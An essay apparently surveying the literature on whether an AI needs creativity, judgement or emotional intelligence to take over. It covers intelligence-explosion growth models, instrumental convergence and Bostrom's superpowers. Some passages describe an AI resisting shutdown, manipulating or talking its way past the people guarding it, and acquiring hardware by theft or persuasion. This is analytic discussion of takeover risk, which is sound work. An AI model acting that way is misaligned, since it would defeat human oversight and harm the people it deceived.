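# Does AI need creativity, judgement or emotional intelligence to pose a takeover risk?

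## What would it mean for a takeover to need human-like qualities?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control, against human wishes, over decisions that humans now make. Some researchers treat it as a serious danger and others as science fiction. People outside the field who don't worry about it often argue that a computer has no creativity, judgement or feelings, so it cannot take over anything. The common reply is that a machine needs none of these to be dangerous if it can improve itself and has a goal to pursue.

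The objection seems to have developed mostly in writing about jobs. The Skeptic's *The fear of job loss due to artificial intelligence is unfounded* (2023) lists imagination and creativity, strategic or critical thinking, and emotional intelligence as uniquely human skills, and concludes that jobs requiring them are safe. Prabhu's *5 Human Skills That Make You Irreplaceable In An AI-Driven World* (2026) makes much the same case for heart, judgement and creativity. Neither article is about takeover. *AI Ain’t Human*, a blog post from ISACA, an association of IT professionals, comes closer to the subject. It expresses doubt that AI will exceed human intelligence, partly because AI systems lack empathy, suffering, fear and a sense of humour.

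Arguments about jobs do not automatically apply to takeover. In the Los Angeles Times' *Five human skills AI still can't match* (2026), Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School recalls a nurse whose care in hospital meant a great deal to him, and says he would not have let a robot do the same. He wanted a human at his bedside, perhaps however well the robot performed. Such a preference can protect a nurse's job, and might also keep machines out of some positions of authority. But a takeover is by definition unwanted, so people's opposition to it is no evidence that a machine could not carry it out.

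On the other side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argue that a system can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious or feels as humans do. They joke that few safety researchers worry about a deadly superintelligence having a poor sense of humour. Their survey is openly hostile to the sceptics, whose views it sorts by type of mistake, so it is a better guide to the replies than to the sceptics' objections.

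### The terms of the dispute

The singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress escapes human control. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, trace the word to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Many versions of the idea rest on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and their abilities grow rapidly. A singularity would not necessarily involve a takeover, because machines could outthink people and still do as people ask. A takeover could also conceivably happen without a singularity, if machines gained control while still falling short of people in some respects.

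A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every domain of interest. What it would do depends on its goals. The literature distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. For someone saving to buy a house, money is an instrumental goal. The house may be instrumental too, if the person's final goal is a quiet life.

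The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), named two theses about goals. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could in principle have counting the digits of pi as its only goal. People often state the thesis too strongly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), for example, describes it as the absence of any correlation between intelligence and beneficial goals. A correlation concerns how often the two occur together, but the thesis is only that almost any combination is possible, even if some are rare.

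Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means serve almost any final goal. The digit-counting machine would count further with more computers and would stop counting if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off. This reasoning doesn't assume ambition or malice, which is why people who fear a takeover think it wouldn't require human motives. Many of their critics think the argument goes wrong here.

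### Performing a quality and having it inside

Much of the disagreement over whether machines "have" creativity, judgement or emotional intelligence arises because each term has two meanings. A system has a quality in the performance sense if it produces the results that people produce by using that quality. It has the quality in the inner sense if it also works or feels inside as a human does. The distinction matters much more for machines than for people, in whom the two normally occur together.

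Psychologists usually define creativity as the production of things that are both new and valuable. New ways of framing a problem count, as well as new answers to an old one. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, in its discussion of creativity and aesthetics, includes the physicist Hermann Bondi's recollection of showing Einstein a suggestion that Bondi thought perfectly reasonable. Einstein did not dispute it, but only said "Oh, how ugly" and lost interest. Einstein's dislike of the suggestion is at least part of creativity in the inner sense. The performance sense concerns only his results, which were theories that were new and turned out to be right. A machine that reached equally good theories without any such dislike would be creative only in the performance sense.

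Judgement is harder to define. It is roughly the ability to decide well what matters and what to do when no rule settles it. Kant pointed out that no set of rules can replace it, because a rule for applying the rules would itself have to be applied. Logan and Braga (2020) retell an example from astronomy in *AI and the Singularity*, an essay collection they edited. A detector at Hanford in Washington State picked up what looked like a gravitational wave from two merging neutron stars. The automated software reported nothing from the other two detectors, in Louisiana and Italy, and on that evidence the team should have dismissed the signal as a fault. Reed Essick, a scientist who thought the data deserved another look, went through the Louisiana recordings by hand and found the signal, which the software had thrown out because of a glitch at that detector. The Italian detector had missed the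 signal because it came from the detector's blind spot.

In the performance sense, Essick's judgement was picking out the one discarded reading that was worth an afternoon's work. In the inner sense, it would include whatever hunch or unease made him do it. The software lacked judgement in the performance sense and missed something important as a result. Logan and Braga conclude from the episode that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence, but one program's failure in 2017 is weak evidence about what every later program must fail to do. The episode also gives no evidence about whether a program would need hunches to do better.

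Psychologists who study emotional intelligence as an ability define it as perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions, both one's own and other people's. De Gruyter's *What Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be Able to Achieve* suggests that an AI assistant in a child's bedroom, given good psychosocial skills, would make an excellent educator, never tired and never unfriendly. But it could not say how it copes emotionally with going grey, since it has no hair and no ageing body. The assistant would have emotional intelligence in the sense of responding well to emotions, at least the child's, but not in the sense of feeling them. Entrepreneur's *Why Humans Still Matter in the Age of Intelligent Machines* makes the same distinction between understanding an emotion and having one.

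Popular versions of the objection tend to conflate the two senses. Prabhu writes that AI cannot feel emotions, and then that humans use theirs to sense tone, read body language and comfort someone who is upset. Machines may well never feel emotions, but we can test them for these abilities, and they may pass next year even if they fail now.

The two senses may be connected, because perhaps a machine can't perform like a human without human-like inner workings. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose studies suggested that emotion plays an important part in human rational thought, and one might infer that a machine without emotions will reason badly. If so, such machines will do badly at tasks that call for judgement, and observers will be able to see this. If machines do well at those tasks, then either the inner workings were not necessary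 or the machines have some equivalent of them. So, as far as a machine's abilities are concerned, the performance sense is the one that bears on takeover.

### What Bostrom's definition already grants

The early literature behind warnings of AI takeover pictured machines with creativity and social skills as well as calculating power. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people in almost every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". These closely resemble the three qualities that the everyday objection says machines lack, although wisdom is broader than judgement and social skills are not quite the same as emotional intelligence.

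Bostrom kept to this view in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), where he explained that by "intelligence" he meant the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, and not just "book-smarts". In his 2014 book, he defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. He no longer listed the examples, but this changes little, since science and persuasion are surely domains of interest.

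The 1998 definition also leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious and has subjective experiences. A digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue would all qualify. Bostrom therefore requires all three qualities in the performance sense and takes no position on the inner sense. He also requires a single intellect, which excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain, and he gives the example that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

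Someone who answers Bostrom by saying that machines have no creativity is therefore predicting that no one will build a superintelligence, not showing a flaw in his account of what one would do. The prediction may be a good one. Defining a thing does not show that anyone can make it, as one of the sceptics in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey points out about the "ultraintelligent machine". The way to assess the prediction is to look at what machines can do and how fast that is changing.

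The everyday reply, that a machine "only" has to improve itself and have a goal, is little better, because it leaves out most of what Bostrom put into his definition of superintelligence. If self-improvement leads to superintelligence in his sense, the resulting system will have scientific creativity and social skills. At most, the reply can mean that nobody has to supply those qualities at the start.

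Bostrom's definition describes a kind of mind, not the minimum a system would need to seize control, so it doesn't settle whether a takeover requires human-like qualities. A system could fall well short of his description and still do great harm.

### Three ways in which a takeover could need a quality

The word "need", like "have", is ambiguous. A takeover could need creativity because creativity is part of what general intelligence means, and only a generally intelligent system could take over. It could also need creativity because some step towards control requires invention. Or it could need some human quality because, without it, the AI would have no motive to try.

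Braga and Logan argue mainly about what intelligence means. They write that human intelligence includes not only logic and computation but also nineteen characteristics they consider unique to humans, from curiosity and imagination through emotions and values to judgement and humour. Supporters of the singularity, they say, ignore these characteristics. *The Singularity Hoax* (Braga and Logan, 2021) repeats the list. In the 2017 paper, which opens the *AI and the Singularity* collection, Logan and Braga admit that they chose the attributes subjectively and say they fear that lowering the bar for intelligence would devalue things they hold dear.

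Even if one shares that fear, the argument does not address whether AI could take over. If the two authors are right about what "intelligent" means, a machine that plans and invents better than any government, but has no sense of humour and feels nothing, is not intelligent, yet its abilities are unchanged. They come close to conceding this when they agree with a reviewer that a singularity which does not duplicate human intelligence is "altogether possible", but they set it aside as outside their subject. The argument from meaning is stronger if intelligence includes reflection on one's goals, because a truly intelligent machine might then reject a harmful goal, though philosophers dispute whether intelligence in that sense is the kind that matters.

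McAleese suggests that to be a major source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster), an AI might need a deep understanding of many domains, enough to carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. His example is an AI that develops and deploys advanced nanotechnology. It would have to understand scientific papers, plan and run experiments, interpret the results, and predict how other actors, such as humans, would behave. Inventing the technology would take creativity, choosing experiments would take judgement, and predicting people would take at least the part of emotional intelligence that involves reading them. McAleese is right to say "might", because the qualities an AI needs depend on how it takes over. If people had already handed it control of the relevant systems, it would have less to invent. But however it takes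 over, it needs these qualities only in the performance sense, since the result of an experiment doesn't depend on whether the experimenter felt curious.

Emotions seem most necessary to a takeover as a source of motive. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report science writer Michael Shermer's view that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature, since humans have emotions and computers do not. On this view, wiping out humanity takes aggression. They also quote a reply that, by the same reasoning, nobody would need to fear heat-seeking missiles, because missiles feel no aggression. A missile still steers to the left when it detects something warm on its left.

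The reply rebuts the claim that harmful, directed behaviour requires an emotion, but it shows little else. People chose the missile's target and fired it, and a missile has never tried to gain control of anything. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why a machine might come to seek power in the service of some other goal, and the missile is no evidence for or against it.

The same example shows how a takeover could need a quality in one way and not in another. The missile needs a heat sensor but not aggression. The same may be true of emotional intelligence. A swindler has to know what the victim hopes for and fears, but does not have to share those feelings. Similarly, a machine that had to talk its way past the people guarding it would need to read them well, but would not need to feel anything. The swindler is still motivated by greed, however, so a sceptic can grant the machine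 all of the swindler's skill and ask what would motivate it instead.

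## Is the singularity about self-improvement or about human traits?

A machine would not need to start with a swindler's skills if it could acquire them by improving itself. Self-improvement is central to the argument for a singularity, which in its original form depends on only one human ability, designing machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the self-improvement argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once someone had designed a good enough machine, he wrote, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent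 machine would be a better designer than the people who built it and should be able to build a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine, and to the one after it.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, which includes creativity and judgement, at least in the performance sense. But his argument relies only on machine design, so a machine that outdid people at that and nothing else could still start the process of self-improvement. It is unclear whether anything could be that good at design without imagination. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark, about the computers he knew, that the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while man has it in imagination. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth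 century, which did not happen.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up enormously afterwards. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people behind in the same way.

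Vinge thought the new intelligence could be artificial, but could also come from large computer networks together with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human brain. A singularity of the last kind would involve all the human traits in question. Vinge also described a world without a singularity, in which hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off. He said that nothing in that world would ever "wake up", which sounds like a point about consciousness, but in his description progress stops because nobody has managed to automate the design work needed to improve hardware further.

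### Chalmers's version without "intelligence"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each is conditional on there being no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a decision to prevent the work, or a lack of desire to do it.

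Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people using foresight ought to manage it faster. AI+ should follow because people can usually improve a method that has worked once, whether programming, machine learning or artificial evolution. Copying a human brain is an exception, since a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. The step to AI++ uses Good's reasoning and relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

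For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a machine could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees, but points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

A more serious worry is that intelligence may not be a single thing that machines can have more of. Chalmers answers by replacing it with two capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that people can build a system with more G than they have, and from then on any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system it can build. The second, H, is any capacity we care about. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as a large enough rise in G always produces some given rise in H. If both conditions hold and nothing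 interferes, both G and H explode.

Suppose G is programming ability and each generation of programs is 10% better at programming than the last. Programming ability then improves a hundredfold in 49 generations. If a hundredfold improvement in some reasoning ability, H, requires a thousandfold improvement in programming, it takes 73 generations. A weak link between the two capacities delays the explosion in H but does not prevent it.

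Chalmers's examples of capacities we care about include doing science, making weapons, taking over the world and being happy. He finds it more plausible that the capacity for science would rise with G than that happiness would, and he suspects that some measures of intelligence correlate less with wisdom than with calculation. He also notes that a system need not have H itself if it can build other systems that do. Deep Blue's engineers built a computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, though they could not have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a machine with no social understanding might write a program that had plenty of it.

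### From research skill to social skill

Bostrom made a similar suggestion in the sixth chapter of his 2014 book, which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that merely argued better than any politician would not have the social manipulation superpower.

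Intelligence amplification, which is skill at improving AI, stands out on the list because an AI could use it to acquire the other five. An AI that was good at AI research but hopeless with people could research how to get better with them. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about the chapter, reports Bostrom's claim that such a system could develop empathy and political acumen as it needed them. It also quotes his warning against anthropomorphising superintelligence. People tend to imagine a brilliant but socially clumsy machine because they have met people like that, and they assume it would stay clumsy.

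Bostrom's claim is plausible for skills that a machine can learn from the enormous quantity of records of what people say and do. It is less plausible for skills that require practice on real people or institutions, because more research would not make a parliament respond any faster. The reading group's summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom emphasises that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans dominance over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. A supercomputer might be far more intelligent than people and still not dominate them, just as elephants do not dominate mice.

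If Bostrom is right, creativity, judgement and emotional intelligence do not matter equally. A machine can acquire emotional intelligence later if it can already do AI research, but it cannot start improving itself without the abilities that research requires. If choosing experiments takes judgement and finding new methods takes creativity, the machine needs both from the start, though only in the performance sense. The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that a machine can do the research somehow, and does not show that it could do so without judgement or creativity.

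### Does skill at a task bring skill at self-improvement?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at doing it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People had made the improvements to deep learning, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

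Walsh, one of the best-known critics of the singularity, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that its growth would run away. His argument does not rely on the familiar objections that machines are not conscious or not creative, which he mentioned but set aside to concentrate on growth.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research. This is correct, but it applies only to a machine that is already superintelligent, and much of the dispute is about how a machine would become superintelligent. Yampolskiy seems to have seen the difficulty, because he called the objection he was answering probably the strongest one to an intelligence explosion.

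If Chalmers's G is the ability to improve AI, then a machine with a lot of G is good at improving AI by definition. But someone has to build such a machine first, and success at speech recognition or chess is poor evidence that anyone is about to. Walsh's remark that the algorithms had not improved themselves was fair in 2016. It is out of date now that AI systems do part of the research on their own successors, though we can't tell from that alone whether the process will accelerate.

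In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad found a related confusion in Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, could decide whether someone designed a computer or "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still much worse at designing machines. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It could show at most that the thesis held then, whereas an intelligence explosion needs it to hold over many generations.

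Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would produce any human insight, and Walsh adapted the example to say that a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human. Both points can be true, because speed helps a great deal only if the system can already do research.

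### How fast would improvement go?

Even if machines can improve themselves, the improvements might shrink. Walsh pointed out that if each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, a system can keep improving forever without more than doubling its intelligence. Chalmers considered a similar case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%.

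Yampolskiy answered that diminishing returns need not have a ceiling. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... keep shrinking, yet their sum eventually passes any number. However, it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. An improvement process like this would have no upper limit, but it would not look much like an explosion.

A singularity depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the research gets harder. In a simple growth model, let A be the level of AI software, and suppose that A is proportional to the total research effort so far raised to some power r. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so their monthly effort is proportional to A. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times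 as long as the previous one.

If r is 2, for instance, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last and about 0.71 times as long. Here is what happens for several values of r if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | about 25 years |
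| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, though some physical limit would stop the process before then. If r is 0.8, progress slows from the start, but it would still produce a remarkable thousandfold improvement in 25 years. The dividing line is r = 1, where growth is exponential.

Bostrom used a different equation, but it can be translated into the same terms. It sets the rate of change of intelligence equal to optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015) considers a system that puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential, as it is when r is 1. But recalcitrance might also rise with intelligence, which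 Benthall says Bostrom does not mention. (According to Thorstad, Bostrom does concede that improvements to computer copies of human brains may soon bring diminishing returns.) Benthall showed that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows linearly over time, as in the r = 0.5 row of the table. In Bostrom's fast scenario, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. On that assumption, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

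The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can derive from the definition of intelligence. Thorstad argues that good ideas generally get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014 to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years.

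The transistor figures are less damaging to the case for a singularity than they seem. Yearly research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. If growth in yearly effort is a fair stand-in for growth in total effort, r for transistors was about 5. Research got harder, but not nearly hard enough to bring r below 1. Thorstad also takes the figures to show that recalcitrance was rising. That is right if recalcitrance means the effort behind each doubling, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit gained. Because each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell more than a hundred-thousandfold.

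In the model, doubling A doubles research effort, but a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at designing chips. Thorstad notes that the transistor count of the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

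This is probably Thorstad's best argument, although it depends on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Walsh had made the general point that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. Neither transistors nor Elo points measure how much more useful research a better system does, which is what we would really like to know.

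For AI software, r is much more uncertain than for transistors. Software has no natural unit to count, and AI researchers' computing power has grown rapidly, so it is difficult to say how much of the progress came from their ideas. It is also risky to assume that r would stay the same through ten doublings. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the actual number is about eight billion. Even when growth really is faster than exponential for a while, we can learn very little from it about where it will stop, so Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts an explosion needs unusually strong evidence.

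### Which parts of the work resist improvement?

Benthall looked at prediction, an ability that almost any plan requires, rather than estimating a growth rate for intelligence as a whole. Hacking involves predicting what a computer network will do, and manipulation involves predicting what people will do. He reasoned that there would be no intelligence explosion if a machine could not easily improve its own ability to predict.

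Benthall modelled the machine as an agent that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Such an agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. It can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, or by having a better prior or better data. Its accuracy cannot exceed that of a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its prior by reasoning, since the prior is by definition what it believes before learning anything. It also cannot get better data by reasoning alone, because it has to observe the world. He concluded that to predict better, a machine would mostly need faster hardware and better data, though not necessarily more data, and that people worried about AI should turn their attention to policy on access to data.

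The analysis rules out a popular picture in which a program on an isolated computer becomes superintelligent within days by rewriting itself, but it is much weaker against other possibilities. A limit on improvement slows a machine only when the machine gets close to it, and Benthall does not estimate how close present machines are. Yampolskiy similarly argues that physical limits may be too far away to matter in practice. The claim about priors also assumes that the agent is fixed. AI researchers constantly try new designs and keep those that learn better, which has much the same effect as finding a better prior. A machine that did AI research could do this too. A program can also generate some of its own data, as when it learns chess by playing against itself.

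Benthall's argument is stronger on hardware and experiments, where Thorstad's discussion of bottlenecks supports him. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An AI might write in a minute the code that took a programmer a month, then wait a month for the test results, or years for someone to build a chip factory. One such bottleneck could hold up everything else, at least until the AI found a way around it.

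Bottlenecks also affect which human qualities a machine would need. When experiments are slow and expensive, judgement about which ones to run becomes more valuable. When other people own the hardware, a machine that needs more of it has to buy it, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over, and persuasion takes some social skill. An intelligence explosion that ran on software alone would require less judgement and social skill.

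### What would the machine want?

Thorstad, who doubts the singularity, and Bostrom, who warns of it, agree on the structure of the argument for takeover risk. Rapid growth is supposed to give an AI the ability to impose its will on humanity. What it would want is a separate question, which Bostrom answers with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Neither follows from the growth model, which has a variable, A, for a system's abilities but none for its goals.

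Good evidently thought that the intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly for humans. In his most famous sentence, he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Walsh and Chalmers both leave out this condition when they quote him, but Vinge includes it. In 1959 Good had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge thought Good too hopeful and said that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But this is a claim about what happens when one party is much cleverer than another, and Vinge supports it only with the analogy.

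An intelligence explosion would not require AI systems to want anything for themselves. A company could tell its AI to design a better one, tell the new one to do the same, and continue for as long as the systems obeyed. Thorstad thinks a takeover is harder to argue for without an explosion. If AI improves slowly, rival systems have time to compete with one another and people have time to react, so anyone who predicts a takeover must explain how a less powerful AI would succeed.

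Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machines might also decide not to build more intelligent successors, perhaps because they were designed not to, or because they were intelligent enough to see that doing so was not in their interests. An AI determined to keep power would have the same reason as people to worry about building something more intelligent than itself.

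## Does AI need creativity, and does it have it?

A machine that improved itself by finding new methods would need creativity from the start. Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, thinks the argument for a singularity fails because software can't supply that creativity itself. In Mind Matters' *Pursuit of the AI Singularity Is Modern Alchemy*, he accepts that software can write software, as when Google generates a page of search results, but he sees no creativity in the page beyond that of the software behind it. He argues that a program could write a better program only if a programmer told it what to do, and then the creativity would be the programmer's.

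In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work with, though in her view the ideas would still come from people.

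Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will produce. Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by their teachers.

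However, surprise is weak evidence of creativity. Marks points out that people are surprised to learn that a group of ferrets is called a business, but a search engine that returns this fact is not being creative. *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) proposes a stricter test. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, not by a hardware fault, and its designers cannot explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

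The test no longer works well, because nobody can explain most of what a large neural network produces in that kind of detail. The network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its designers did not choose one by one, so a botched sum would pass as easily as a new theorem. Accepting "training adjusted the numbers" as an explanation would not fix the test, since an equally general account of brains would then disqualify people. The test measures how well the designers understand their machine, which has little to do with the quality of its output.

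### Deutsch's creative machine would be a person

The physicist David Deutsch thinks machines can be creative. The subtitle of his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* states that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build it. He thinks the ability to create new explanations distinguishes human brains from all other physical systems, and that programmers cannot specify this ability in the way they specify other functions. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people form theories by guessing, then criticising and testing their guesses, rather than by extracting theories from data.

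In a 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, had made no progress in six decades. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader replied that methods for reasoning with probabilities had been a very important advance. Deutsch would presumably answer that these methods extract patterns from data, which is not the ability he has in mind. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies his view to language models, arguing that they only remix what exists and that warnings about AI wrongly treat them as minds.

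In a passage published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch also argues that an AGI would be a person, because creating explanations is what makes people morally and intellectually significant, and that it would be racist to deny a silicon brain that status. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is more about "choosing motivations" than turning them into actions. This matters for takeover because a machine that was creative in his sense could change its own goals, including any that its makers had given it.

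If Deutsch is right, the superintelligence that never questions its one final goal of computing digits of pi could not exist, because anything clever enough to outthink humanity could also abandon that goal. But the ability to change goals is no reason to expect obedience. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that AGIs should be free to conjecture, a proposal that the book's editor notes several other contributors would consider dangerous. An AGI that chooses its own aims may choose to help others or to rule them, and whether reflection would favour the better choice is a separate dispute.

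### Combining, exploring and transforming

These critics do not all mean the same kind of creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three. The first is combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The second is exploring an accepted style of thinking to find out what its rules allow. She says that professional artists and scientists spend most of their time on exploration, and that even Mozart did. The third is transforming the style by changing one of its rules, which makes new ideas possible. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, so nobody could describe benzene correctly until Friedrich von Kekulé allowed the string to close into a ring.

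Lovelace accepted that a machine could explore, since her musical Engine would have worked within the rules of harmony, but she denied that it could do something closer to transformation. Marks applies the same standard. In his view, a program trained on Bach that writes like Bach is only mimicking, but one that went on to write like Wagner or Stravinsky would be creative. By that standard, most human artists and scientists are not being creative most of the time. Deutsch's new explanations mostly require transformation too, though some come from combination, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.

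Boden thought combining ideas was the easiest kind of creativity for people and the hardest for computers. A computer can combine ideas at random, but recognising the interesting combinations takes knowledge of the world that people build up over a lifetime. One of the best programs she could find was JAPE, which used a network of more than 30,000 items to make up riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." She wrote that no AI system of the time had anything like an adult's stock of concepts. Companies have since trained language models on a large part of everything people have written, so what she saw in 2009 as computers' main weakness may now be a strength.

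She also answered the complaint that computers do only what they are programmed to do. A computer can do only what its program *enables* it to do, but that includes a lot that the programmer could not have done or described. Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Marks defines creativity as a program doing something it was not programmed to do, which is ambiguous. AARON qualifies if this means doing something that no programmer spelled out. But if it means doing something that the program does not make possible, no machine could qualify, and no discovery about machines would count as evidence either way.

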